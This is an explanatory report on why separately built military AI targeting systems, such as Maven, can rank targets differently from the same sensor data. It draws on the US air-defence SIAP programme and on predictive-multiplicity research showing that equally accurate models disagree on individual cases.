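# Conflicting targeting recommendations from separately built military AI systems

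## What are these systems, and over what can they disagree?

A military decision-support system is software that processes data and makes recommendations to a person, who decides. When armed forces use one for targeting, the data come from drones, satellites, radars, intercepted communications and written reports. The recommendation is often a ranked list of objects that may be worth striking, with the means to strike them. Armed forces adopted such software largely because they collect more data than people can review. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite-imagery company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's images.

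Different companies have built these systems at different times, and two systems given the same data can rank different targets first. A commander's staff then has two target lists but only one set of weapons. To judge whether anything has gone wrong, the staff needs to know where in the processing the lists began to differ. The two systems discussed here, System A and System B, are invented, as are their figures.

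### From sensor data to a ranked list

Before the software can list a vehicle parked under trees near a road junction as a recommended target, it has to complete six stages.

1. Detect. The software searches each image or radar return for anything that resembles an object of interest and gives it a score. It reports the vehicle only if the score passes a threshold, a cut-off that designers or users choose.
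2. Join detections into tracks. A drone films the vehicle at 10:00, and a radar picks up something 300 metres away at 10:04. The software assigns the two sightings to one vehicle or to two. Each resulting track is a running record of one object believed to exist, with its position, movement and identity.
3. Identify. Identification is the judgement of what an object is and whose it is. Here the software compares the track with reference data, meaning stored information such as site records and no-strike lists. The output may be a probability: 80% a missile launcher, 20% a fuel truck.
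4. Value. How much would the loss of this object help the operation? A launcher may matter most to a force under missile attack, and a fuel truck to a force that wants to halt a tank column.
5. Rank. The software combines value with other considerations, such as certainty, urgency and risk to civilians, and puts the objects in order. That order is the targeting priority.
6. Match. The software pairs each target with a means of action: an aircraft, a missile, a jammer, or simply another look.

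Each stage works on the output of the stage before it, so an early error carries through to later stages. If two sightings of one launcher are recorded as two tracks, the later stages will value, rank and match two launchers.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an invented example of what the user sees. The software combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by nearby civilians. It then gives analysts a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each. One analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for an option that uses only forces already in the area, and the new option involves a weapon with a larger blast radius. The officers have to weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added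 danger to civilians.

Targeting is only one use of the software. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines this class of software by six functions: ingesting data, generating information for each user, letting users build their own displays, automating the steps that carry out a decision, sharing its store of knowledge, and exchanging data directly with existing systems. Most of the targeting chain falls under the first two functions.

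### Whose priorities?

Under military doctrine, staff decide which targets matter before using sensors to search for them. The U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023) orders the work as decide, detect, deliver and assess.

The standard for that decision is the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state. The staff uses it to draft a high-payoff target list, which the commander approves, of the targets whose loss would most help the operation. For a river crossing, enemy artillery within range of the bridges might be at the top and supply trucks near the bottom. After the crossing, when the enemy is retreating and short of fuel, the trucks might move up the list. The staff also writes target selection standards, which set how accurate and recent a sighting must be before anyone attacks.

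A system that ranks targets is supposed to apply priorities that people have already set. Those priorities can change faster than the planning process can respond. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall that General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, was frustrated when newly urgent targets waited three or four days for a place in the air plan.

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the commander of a joint force sets targeting priorities with advice from the subordinate commanders of land, sea and air forces, who also nominate targets. Military lawyers advise on the law and the rules of engagement. The joint commander may delegate both the validation of targets and the approval of the joint integrated prioritized target list, the merged list for the whole force, so someone lower in the chain of command may give the approval.

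Palantir, which builds the main US system, also says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve targets (Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, 2026, a Reuters story). Rosen and Anderson-Samways don't dispute the formal position, but they object that the software has already shaped the choice by the time a person makes it. For example, an officer who approves the top ten entries on a list may never look at the fortieth.

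### The Maven Smart System in late 2026

The main US system is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, founded by the Pentagon in 2017. At first, the project used software to label objects in drone video. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it soon afterwards.

Maven puts many data feeds on one map. At Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS. The map outlines potential targets in yellow and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. A user selects a detected object and compares the available aircraft or missiles by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and follows its effects on the same screen.

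Public evidence that Maven itself ranks targets by importance is thinner than its reputation would suggest. CSIS describes an algorithm that proposes and ranks strike assets for a target the user has already picked, but does not describe Maven ranking the targets themselves. Tom's Hardware reports an official's claim that Maven can produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, but that rate doesn't show whether Maven ranks them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, writing about such systems in general, give the example of software that "relays" priorities to an artillery planner, which would be consistent with people having set the priorities beforehand.

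Its spread is much better documented. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write, 20 people were doing targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a senior official told a conference Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, took place between those months. At the same conference, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. These are the Pentagon's own figures, and they measure tempo, not how many of the 13,000 were the right targets.

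In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formally approved programme with its own budget line, by the end of September. Harper, writing eight days before the deadline, mentions the order but does not say whether it had been carried out. In *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, Terrill (2026) reported that a licence agreement of 1 October opened Maven to every command in the Marine Corps, including the reserves.

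### Why several systems remain

The Pentagon is partly moving towards a single system. Its AI chief says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" others. In his testimony to a House subcommittee, *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Stanley recalled analysts swivelling between eight disconnected screens.

But the consolidation is incomplete. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes a combined $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a separate battle-management platform meant to complement it. CSIS also cites a 2025 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, of duplicated efforts across the military departments. Many units are acquiring and testing their own decision-support systems, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. The US Air Force has run experiments that tested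 several vendors' tools on the same planning problems. Older software also remains in use. Maven passes fire orders to the system that the Army and Marines use to control artillery, and the Air Force still builds its daily air plan around a decades-old program.

A coalition adds more systems. NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025, Ukraine has Delta, and Israel has Gospel and Lavender. Allies may also define "target" differently. *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine, defines a target as any area, structure, object, person or group against which forces can use a capability to create a physical or psychological effect, and it includes people's attitudes. The United States entered a reservation and keeps a narrower definition, under which a target is an entity or object that performs a function for the enemy. Two allied systems, each set up to follow its own side's doctrine, could therefore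 disagree about what counts as a target.

Even a single screen can combine output from several models. Maven displays detections from other Maven programs and from outside software. It also uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to answer questions in plain English and suggest courses of action, or plans for carrying out a task. According to CSIS, this model was Anthropic's Claude until a dispute over limits on its military use led the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026 and require Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from their work for the department.

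On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements that clear more AI companies for its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, plus Oracle, which was added hours later, so some reports count seven. The War Department (formerly the Department of Defense) says in its release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, that one aim is to avoid depending on a single vendor. The release does not mention target ranking, and CSIS could not tell which companies' models, if any, would end up inside Maven. The agreements widen the choice of models that might one day be used to produce a recommendation, but they are not evidence that eight models are ranking targets now. Whether a force is better off with one system or several is disputed.

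### Facts, value and action

Two surveyors inspect the same old house and disagree about the facts. One thinks a dark patch on the bedroom ceiling is an active leak, and the other thinks it is a stain from years ago.

Suppose instead that both find a leaking roof and a broken boiler. One would fix the roof first because water damage gets more expensive to repair every week. The other would start with the boiler because it is January and the tenant is 85. They disagree about value, or what matters most. They could also agree to put the roof first but disagree about action, or what to do now, because one wants a tarpaulin up tonight and the other won't send anyone up a wet ladder.

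Two systems can rank targets differently for several reasons, and the target lists alone don't show which one applies. For example, System A may rank a suspected air-defence radar above a fuel depot, while System B ranks the depot first. If A gives a 90% chance that the object is a working radar and B gives 40% because it resembles a known decoy, the systems disagree about facts, and the cause lies in detection, tracking or identification. If both give 90%, but A's settings weight air defences above fuel and B's do the reverse, they disagree about value. Or both may score the radar as more important, but B puts the depot first because an aircraft overhead can reach it now and nothing can reach the radar until evening.

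Disagreements about what an object is need a different remedy from disagreements about which targets matter more. A closer look at an object may settle whether it is a radar. Photographs can't settle whether radars matter more than fuel to the operation, so the staff has to go back to the commander's intent, which may be too general to decide it.

Disagreements about action are messier because they mix calculation with forecasts. An earlier CSET report distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, and treats uncertainty about what the enemy will do as impossible to remove fully. Software can calculate the flight time to the depot, but its prediction of whether the radar crew will pack up before evening is closer to a guess, and two systems can guess differently from identical data.

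### The public record on real conflicts

Neither the CSIS explainer nor Stanley's testimony describes two fielded AI systems giving opposed target priorities. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list many ways decision-support systems can fail, from corrupted training data to users who trust the output too much, but they don't include a clash between two systems. None of these works was written to find such clashes, and armed forces would have good reason to classify one. The lack of examples is therefore weak evidence about how often clashes happen, and a case may be on record elsewhere.

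The closest example of such a disagreement in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco involves no AI. Staffs have recently built the joint prioritized target list largely in Excel and PowerPoint. Keeping the versions at different commands consistent has been notoriously hard, so two headquarters can have different priorities simply because one has an older spreadsheet.

Evidence about why two systems differ and how people cope comes instead from controlled tests, older air-defence systems, and other fields in which two models or two advisers judge the same case. The air-defence systems are the closest military comparison. Patriot and Aegis, which the United States fielded in the 1980s, contained rule-based programs that could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched that mode on. The comparison is limited because an air-defence crew may have only moments to judge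 an incoming aircraft. The standard US cycle for planned air strikes takes 72 hours, which leaves far more time to notice that two target lists differ and ask why.

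## How can the same sensor feed produce two different battlefield pictures?

Two target lists can differ before either system has assigned a value to any target. System A might show one missile launcher at a road junction where System B shows two fuel trucks.

Two systems said to have "identical data" usually receive the same drone video and radar returns, but they often analyze different inputs. Each system combines the feed with its own reference data and the tracks it built earlier, so a system restarted at noon has less track history that afternoon than one that has run since dawn. Each system also preprocesses the feed itself by resizing images, adjusting times and positions, and discarding some data before analysis begins.

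Much of the public evidence on how pictures diverge comes from US air defence around 2000. Ships, aircraft and missile batteries exchanged tracks over radio data links and often ended up with different pictures of the same airspace. *The Single Integrated Air Picture* (Masinsin, 2000), a Marine Corps War College paper, gives an example in which track 1057 appeared as hostile on one unit's screen and as unknown on an AWACS radar aircraft's. Fixed rules are enough to make two systems disagree, though trained models can also disagree about the same image for reasons specific to those models.

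### Times, positions and discarded data

Suppose a radar measures a truck's position at 10:00:00 and the report arrives 30 seconds later. System A timestamps the report with the measurement time, and System B uses the arrival time. The truck is moving at 15 metres per second, so at 10:00:30 System A moves its marker forward 450 metres to allow for the delay, while System B leaves its marker where the truck was at 10:00:00. For a jet moving at 250 metres per second, a two-second disagreement puts the markers 500 metres apart.

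The systems can also disagree about where an object is. A radar measures distance and direction, and software converts these into a point on a map. If the radar's north alignment is off by 3 milliradians, about a sixth of a degree, an object 300 kilometres away will appear 900 metres to one side. (Masinsin put the effect of "a few milli-radians" at tens of kilometres, which is far too high.) Both systems receive the same skewed reports, but they will place the object at different points if A corrects the error using a second sensor and B doesn't. Latitude and longitude also depend on a mathematical model of the Earth's shape, so software that reads coordinates with the wrong model can misplace a building by hundreds of metres.

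Systems also discard data, sometimes without alerting the user. Masinsin described a Marine Corps air operations centre that could hold 250 tracks and dropped any beyond that without displaying them. In exercises off Virginia, traffic from a nearby civilian airport and a naval air station pushed the number of aircraft above that limit. A system with room for 1,000 tracks would have shown aircraft that were missing from the Marines' screens.

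Image software can also lose information when it shrinks images. In a photograph where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, a six-metre truck is 20 pixels long. If System B shrinks every image to a quarter of its width and height to save computing time, the truck becomes five pixels long. The launch tube that would distinguish a launcher from a fuel truck may have disappeared before B's detection software runs.

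### One object or two?

Suppose a sensor feed contains two returns 400 metres apart. System A treats returns within 500 metres of each other as one object, so it shows one. System B uses a limit of 300 metres, so it shows two. If A places its marker midway between the returns, the marker is 200 metres from each, possibly in an empty field.

Neither distance is right in every case. A single vehicle could easily have driven 400 metres between readings taken a few minutes apart. But if both sensors took their readings at the same moment, one vehicle can't account for both returns unless at least one position is badly wrong.

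More careful software therefore compares the gap with the expected sensor error. Suppose both systems join two returns when the gap is less than twice its typical error. System A uses a typical error of 150 metres for each position. If the two errors are independent, the typical error in the gap is √(150² + 150²), or about 212 metres. The 400-metre gap is 1.9 times that, so A joins the returns. System B uses 100 metres for each position, which gives a typical error of about 141 metres in the gap. The 400-metre gap is 2.8 times that, so B keeps the returns apart. The systems have the same feed and the same rule but count different numbers of vehicles because they use different figures for sensor error.

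Software also has to decide when to split a track. Two fighters in close formation may look like a single contact on radar, and when they separate, the system should start a second track. Masinsin blamed much of the disparity between air-defence systems on their different versions of the rules for joining and splitting tracks. When aircraft fly close together, a system can also swap their labels and mark a hostile aircraft as "friend".

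Both faults appeared in a 1999 evaluation of how well US air-defence units shared identifications. Operators saw many duplicate tracks, and friendly tracks became associated with hostile groups. The figures were classified, so Masinsin, an officer, published colour ratings based on his own judgement, which outsiders can't check against the data. He gave the worst rating to clarity (freedom from duplicate tracks) and to continuity of identification.

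### Labels and thresholds

A system can label a track only with the identities on its list. In Masinsin's table, Link 11, the older of two US data links, had four identities: pending, unknown, friend and hostile. Link 16 had those four plus assumed friend, neutral, suspect and undefined. When a Link 16 unit passed a "suspect" track to a Link 11 unit, the receiving unit's system might change the label to "hostile" or "unknown", or might not display the track at all.

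Two targeting systems can report the same object differently because their lists of object classes differ. If System A's list includes "decoy" and System B's includes only "launcher" and "truck", B will either label a decoy as a launcher or a truck or not report it at all, no matter how clear the photograph is.

Systems also differ in how long they keep a label. Masinsin explained that when a radar loses an aircraft behind a hill for long enough, the system drops the track along with its identity and has to identify the aircraft again when it reappears. Suppose System A keeps a lost track for 60 seconds and System B for 20. If a vehicle labeled "hostile" on both systems drives behind a building for 40 seconds, it reappears as hostile on A but as a new, unidentified object on B.

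After scoring an object, each system applies a threshold to determine whether to display it. If an object scores 0.62 in both systems, System A, which reports everything above 0.5, will show it, but System B, which reports only objects above 0.7, will not. An officer comparing the screens would think the systems disagreed, even though they assessed the object identically.

The choice of threshold depends on which mistakes a force would rather make. Suppose 1,000 objects score between 0.5 and 0.7, and 600 of them are real targets. System A shows all 1,000, including 400 false alarms. System B shows none of them, so it misses the 600 real targets. A unit under missile attack might prefer A's threshold, while a staff selecting targets in a crowded town might prefer B's.

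B's screen is empty whether an object scored 0.69, an object scored 0.02 or an image never arrived. If B displayed scores below its threshold, the officer could see that B had also detected the object.

### Records of different age

A walled compound was an army depot until two years ago, when the army moved out and a food distributor moved in. Analysts corrected the site record last spring. System A has the corrected record, but System B still has a copy from the winter before, which lists the site as a depot. This morning both systems receive the same image of six trucks at the loading bay. System A labels the trucks civilian, and System B labels them military supply vehicles.

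More video of the trucks probably won't settle this, because a truck carrying food can look much like an army supply truck from above. The staff would do better to compare the two records by when someone last checked the entry, as well as by when the file was downloaded. A no-strike list that arrived yesterday can contain an entry that nobody has reviewed for six years. Giving both systems the same file would make them agree about the compound, but if the entry is out of date, both will be wrong.

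Some software looks for changes by comparing a new image with a stored one, and two systems can also disagree because they use different stored images. If System A compares this morning's image with last week's, it may find nothing new. If System B compares the same image with last year's, it may flag a building that went up several months ago. Both results are correct, but only System B draws attention to the site.

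### The Single Integrated Air Picture

The US armed forces spent about a decade trying to get their air-defence systems to show the same picture, though they had known about the problem for much longer. In 1984 a team from CNA, a US research organisation, found in tests that the Navy's Aegis system tracked aircraft very well but was much less effective at sharing the results over data links. In 2001 Congress's auditors at the GAO also warned, in *Combat Identification Systems*, that agencies that build major systems before agreeing on an overall design often end up with systems that duplicate one another and fit together badly.

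The joint Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) effort began in 2000 and aimed to give every airborne object exactly one track with one identity. Masinsin explained that each ship, aircraft or battery would build this picture for itself from shared data, rather than receive it from a headquarters. For that to work, every system had to process the data in the same way.

Colonel Harry Dutchyshyn, deputy director of the programme's engineering office, illustrated the problem in a March 2005 briefing, *Implementing the JBMC2 Roadmap*. He put two maps side by side, labelled "System A's View Of The World" and "System B's View Of The World". The invented systems in this report have the same names only by coincidence. His captions pointed out a single aircraft that appeared as two, an object that looked friendly but wasn't, and something that had gone unreported.

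He listed nine causes, which the programme called "deadly sins". They concerned units with their own radars as well as shared data, so some would matter less to two systems on a single feed. The last column below is an inference from his short descriptions.

| Cause | What went wrong | Could it split two systems on one feed? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Units had no common time standard | Yes |
| Navigation | Units had trouble combining satellite and inertial positioning | Only if one system corrects the error |
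| Tracking | Systems tracked poorly and miscalculated the quality of their tracks | Yes |
| Connectivity | Relays and data links had too little reach or capacity | No, if both receive the whole feed |
| "Gridlock" | Units failed to agree on one coordinate frame | Yes |
| Identification | Automatic identification worked differently in each system | Yes |
| Message standards | Systems implemented the standards differently | Yes |
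| Procedures | Joint tactics and procedures fell short | Yes, if users choose different settings |
| Network | Units designed or managed the network badly | No, if both receive the whole feed |

Out-of-date site records are not on the list, probably because an air picture mostly shows moving objects. They could matter a great deal for a list of buildings and parked vehicles.

Masinsin illustrated the trouble with message standards using an optional change to Link 16. Its text included an assurance to the services that systems without the change would be no worse off. Only some systems adopted it, and in a later operation the others failed to show where incoming ballistic missiles were predicted to land.

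In the 2006 briefing *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP)*, programme leaders Fairbairn, Wilson and colleagues partly blamed ambiguous "paper" specifications for systems that diverged. If programmers are instructed to "join tracks that represent the same object", one team may choose a limit of 500 metres and another 300, and both can claim to have followed the specification.

Their remedy was a specification that could run as software, the Integrated Architecture Behavior Model. It included a description of how the system should behave that did not depend on any particular computer, a library of algorithms, and a working version for comparison. Each service would use the model to write code for its own ships, aircraft or ground stations. Testers would then run known scripts with expected outputs and compare each service's system with the model. Dutchyshyn called the model a "software jig",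 after the guide a carpenter uses to cut every piece to the same shape.

With such a model, A and B would use the same joining distance. They would both show one object or both show two, though the distance could still be wrong. The programme measured accuracy separately from "commonality", which meant that all participants held the same track number, position and identity. Two systems could therefore score perfectly on commonality while both wrongly showing the same object as friendly.

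By March 2005 the engineering office had released 21 versions of the model. Contractors had translated it for every system environment they tried, but they hadn't yet put the result into a weapon system, and the trials gave too little information to confirm the cost. A six-person industry team spent about a month at the office in 2004 and found that developers hadn't always reviewed their code and had sent versions to outside test sites at the same time as to their own quality checkers. The team also found that the office couldn't trace all of the model's requirements back to military needs. In his briefing, which was the programme's own account of the review, Dutchyshyn reported a fix for each problem and said that the team saw significant potential in the approach.

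In 2006 the services planned to start with about a dozen systems, including AWACS, Aegis ships and the Army's new air-defence command system. Fairbairn and colleagues warned that some existing systems had too little computing power and bandwidth for the model.

### What became of the shared model

The public record of the programme's end is mostly in budget documents, which give few reasons for it. In fiscal year 2009, the Navy was still connecting shipboard sensors to the model for tests. Under the revised plan for 2010, the Pentagon would instead develop a Joint Track Manager that combined existing technologies with systems already in use. The U.S. Air Force noted that the Quadrennial Defense Review, the Pentagon strategy review held every four years, would assess how to proceed using SIAP technologies and two other tracking networks.

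The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) shows the joint programme office's funding for that year falling from $34.9 million to $14.9 million. The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) lists $52.5 million for its own SIAP work in 2010, nothing in the years after, and a total cost of $362.3 million.

A year later, the U.S. Air Force recorded in its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) that its SIAP programme element, the budget line that paid for the work, would be "terminated at the end of FY11". The Army and Navy were to "harvest any usable components" from the model for the Joint Track Manager. The Air Force did not explain the decision. Given the earlier warnings, cost and the limits of older systems are plausible reasons, but the exhibits don't confirm either.

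A joint engineering team took over part of the work. Its job was to recommend gradual improvements to systems the services were already buying, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012). In 2011 the team ran a "bridge demonstration" between an Army fire-control network and the Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability. A bridge can carry data between two networks without making them process it the same way.

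The Navy's network addressed the problem differently. Ships on older data links exchanged finished tracks, so each ship received the results of the others' joining and filtering. Masinsin explained that ships with Cooperative Engagement Capability exchanged the radar measurements and combined them into one continuous track. When one radar lost an aircraft, measurements from another filled the gap, so the aircraft kept its identity.

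The Navy also kept the idea of common tracking software, and in 2010 it budgeted to put two shared track-management components into its modernised Aegis ships. In the same budget exhibit, it listed faults it still had to fix, including limits on filtering and problems with how systems matched tracks from data links and managed identities. Masinsin had described all three kinds of fault ten years earlier.

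The budget exhibits record a change of plan, not a failed test, so the end of the programme doesn't show that an executable specification can't work. The episode does suggest that a correct diagnosis isn't enough. The services had agreed on the causes of their conflicting pictures and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a common remedy, but each still had its own systems to maintain and its own upgrade schedule to meet.

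Similar problems continue in newer programmes. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) reports that analysts who work across disconnected systems enter data by hand. Manual entry is another point at which two pictures can diverge. GAO also found the services working "largely in isolation" six years into the Pentagon's current effort to connect its forces. Written standards still leave room for interpretation. Officials told GAO that satellite makers have read the same standard for optical communication terminals differently, SpaceNews reports. As a result, some missile-tracking data may at first have to go to the ground for processing and back to space, which adds delay.

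## Why do equally accurate models disagree about the same object?

Suppose engineers removed every difference described so far. Systems A and B now use the same clock, joining distance, site records and threshold, and both receive the same sharp image of a vehicle under a net. System A still labels the vehicle a launcher, and System B labels it a fuel truck. Each system gave the right label 95% of the time in tests.

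Two equally accurate models can disagree about an object without a fault in either system. Each model learned to tell launchers from fuel trucks through training software, which adjusted millions of numbers inside the model until it labeled most of a set of example images correctly. Many different settings of those numbers reach about the same accuracy but can produce different mistakes. As a result, models that are almost equally accurate can give conflicting answers on particular cases, which Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) call predictive multiplicity in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*.

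### Ties on average accuracy

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to such ties, which he called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which several witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. As Marx and colleagues recount, Breiman worried that if two equally good models point to different causes, an analyst can't rely on either one alone to explain how the world works. Marx and colleagues asked instead how many individual answers depend on which model someone happened to pick.

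In a simple example, 100 cases each have two yes-or-no features, and the right answer is "yes" when exactly one feature is present. The models add up a weight for each feature and compare the total with a cut-off, so they cannot represent this rule. Four models tie for the best score, with 75 cases right, and each is wrong about a different group of 25.

| Features present | Right answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
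|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (25 cases) | No | No | No | No | Yes (wrong) |
| Second only (25 cases) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes |
| First only (25 cases) | Yes | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes | Yes |
| Both (25 cases) | No | Yes (wrong) | No | No | No |

Any two of these four models disagree on 50 cases, and there is no case on which all four agree. More testing on cases of the same kind wouldn't break the tie.

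Marx and colleagues define two measures. Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that would change if a user replaced the chosen model with a single competing model. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one competing model contradicts the chosen one. In the example, discrepancy is 50% and ambiguity is 100%.

Marx and colleagues also applied both measures to US records used to predict reoffending. One model was 1% less accurate than the best model but contradicted it on more than 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on the choice of model. They used software that searches for the most conflicting models, so two models picked at random would probably conflict less often.

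### What picks one model from the tie

Equally accurate models disagree partly by chance, because training usually starts from random numbers. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of one image model on the same photographs and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. The copies were almost equally accurate, at about 75.9%, but two of them typically gave different labels to 16% of the test photographs. They call the cause underspecification, meaning that the training data and the usual accuracy test don't contain enough information to single out one model.

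Equally accurate models can also disagree because their developers made different choices. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) lists several of these choices, including the data, features, type of model and settings. Two companies are unlikely to make all of them in the same way.

People also choose the labels. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) used chest X-rays with some findings labelled "uncertain". Following an earlier protocol, they counted "uncertain" as "present" for three conditions and as "absent" for the others. Suppose two builders train on the same photographs, but System A's builder labels every "possible launcher" a launcher and System B's builder labels them all trucks. The two models would learn different boundaries between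 launchers and trucks. Each builder could report 95% accuracy against its own labels, but the two figures wouldn't measure quite the same thing.

Different training data can add conflicts that a change of seed would not reveal. Frohnapfel and colleagues trained sets of 253 decision trees, a simple type of model, to predict from US survey data whether a person had a job. The trees conflicted about more people when each learned from a fresh sample of 7,000 people than when all learned from the same 7,000. The researchers counted trees as comparable if their accuracy was within 10 percentage points of the best, a loose standard for equal accuracy. Rival companies rarely train on the same images, so experiments that vary only the seed probably understate how often their systems would conflict.

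### Limits on how often two systems can conflict

Two systems' error rates limit how often they can conflict. When a judgement has only two possible answers, such as "launcher" and "not a launcher", the systems conflict only if exactly one of them is wrong. If both are wrong, they agree, because there is only one wrong answer.

Let e1 be System A's error rate, e2 System B's error rate and b the share of objects that both get wrong. A alone is wrong on a share e1 − b of the objects, and B alone is wrong on a share e2 − b. The share on which they conflict, d, is therefore:

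d = (e1 − b) + (e2 − b) = e1 + e2 − 2b

The overlap b can't be larger than the smaller of the two error rates. When it is that large, the share of conflicts d equals |e1 − e2|. If e1 and e2 add up to 1 or less, b can also be zero, and then d equals e1 + e2. So d always lies between |e1 − e2| and e1 + e2.

For 1,000 objects and two systems that are each 95% accurate, the possibilities include these:

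| Both wrong | Only A wrong | Only B wrong | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The systems could therefore conflict on between 0 and 100 of the objects, and the accuracy figures alone don't determine the number. Some conflict is unavoidable when the accuracies differ. A 98% accurate system and a 90% accurate one must conflict on at least 80 objects in 1,000 and can conflict on as many as 120. Marx and colleagues prove the same upper limit in a slightly different form. If the best model has error rate R and its competitor's error rate is at most ε higher, the two can conflict on at most 2R + ε of the cases.

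A hundred conflicts in 1,000 may include every object that matters most. Suppose only 40 of the 1,000 vehicles are launchers. System A finds 20 of them, misses the other 20 and mistakes 30 trucks for launchers. System B finds only the 20 that A missed and mistakes 30 different trucks for launchers. Each system makes 50 mistakes and is 95% accurate, but they disagree about all 40 launchers.

With more than two labels, the limits stay the same, but both systems can be wrong when they disagree. If A reports a launcher and B reports a fuel truck, the vehicle may be a crane.

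*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows that two systems can also give the same yes-or-no answers but different scores. Suppose A scores two vehicles at 0.9 and 0.6, and B scores them at 0.6 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, both systems report both vehicles. But if the scores count towards the ranking, the two systems may rank the vehicles in opposite orders.

### Conflicts measured in hospitals and prisons

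Lockfisch and colleagues trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical image: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. In the main experiment they used four model designs. For each combination of design and image type, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer.

A case counted as unstable if the 50 models didn't all give the same diagnosis. That was true of 1.2% of the blood-cell images with one model design and 50% of the breast ultrasounds with another. The blood-cell models were trained on almost 12,000 images and averaged 99.2% accuracy. The ultrasound models were trained on 546 images and averaged 88.5%, with only 156 test images.

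A case counted as unstable if even one of the 50 ultrasound models disagreed with the rest, so the 50% figure doesn't mean that two models disagreed about half the patients. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a rule from earlier research that two models trained in the same way disagree about as often as each is wrong. The rule assumes that the models as a group are well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often they are right. By that rule, two 95% accurate systems would conflict on about 50 of 1,000 objects, halfway between the limits. The rule is only approximate. D'Amour and colleagues' photograph models were wrong 24% of the time but disagreed on 16% of the photographs.

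The medical models may not have been as evenly matched as they first appeared. Lockfisch and colleagues first compared confidence intervals, the ranges within which each model's true accuracy probably lies. In the main experiment, this method couldn't distinguish 998 of the 1,000 models from the best model in their group. But it misses small differences, and the researchers found fewer ties when they compared models case by case. For CT scans and one of the designs, only 12% of the other models were statistically indistinguishable from the best on the test images. Every group still had some models tied with the best.

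Conflicts were less common than one might expect in recidivism prediction, a much noisier problem. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, software that prison staff in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk that inmates will reoffend. They built new scoring models from records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, training them on earlier years and testing them on 1,881 people released in 2019. They collected 78 models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups of people. Two of these models picked at random agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%.

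Two models disagreed about 9% of people, far below the worst case. If each of the 78 models were wrong about a third of people, roughly the error rate of the models from which Singh and Castillo started their search, disagreement would be greatest when the errors were spread as evenly as possible. For each person, 26 models would then be wrong and 52 would be right. That makes 26 × 52 = 1,352 conflicting pairs out of a possible 3,003, so two models would disagree about 45% of people.

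The models differed widely in how they weighted particular factors, but their mistakes overlapped. About 28% of the people who did not reoffend were wrongly flagged by all 78 models. Most conflicts concerned people whose scores were close to the cut-off.

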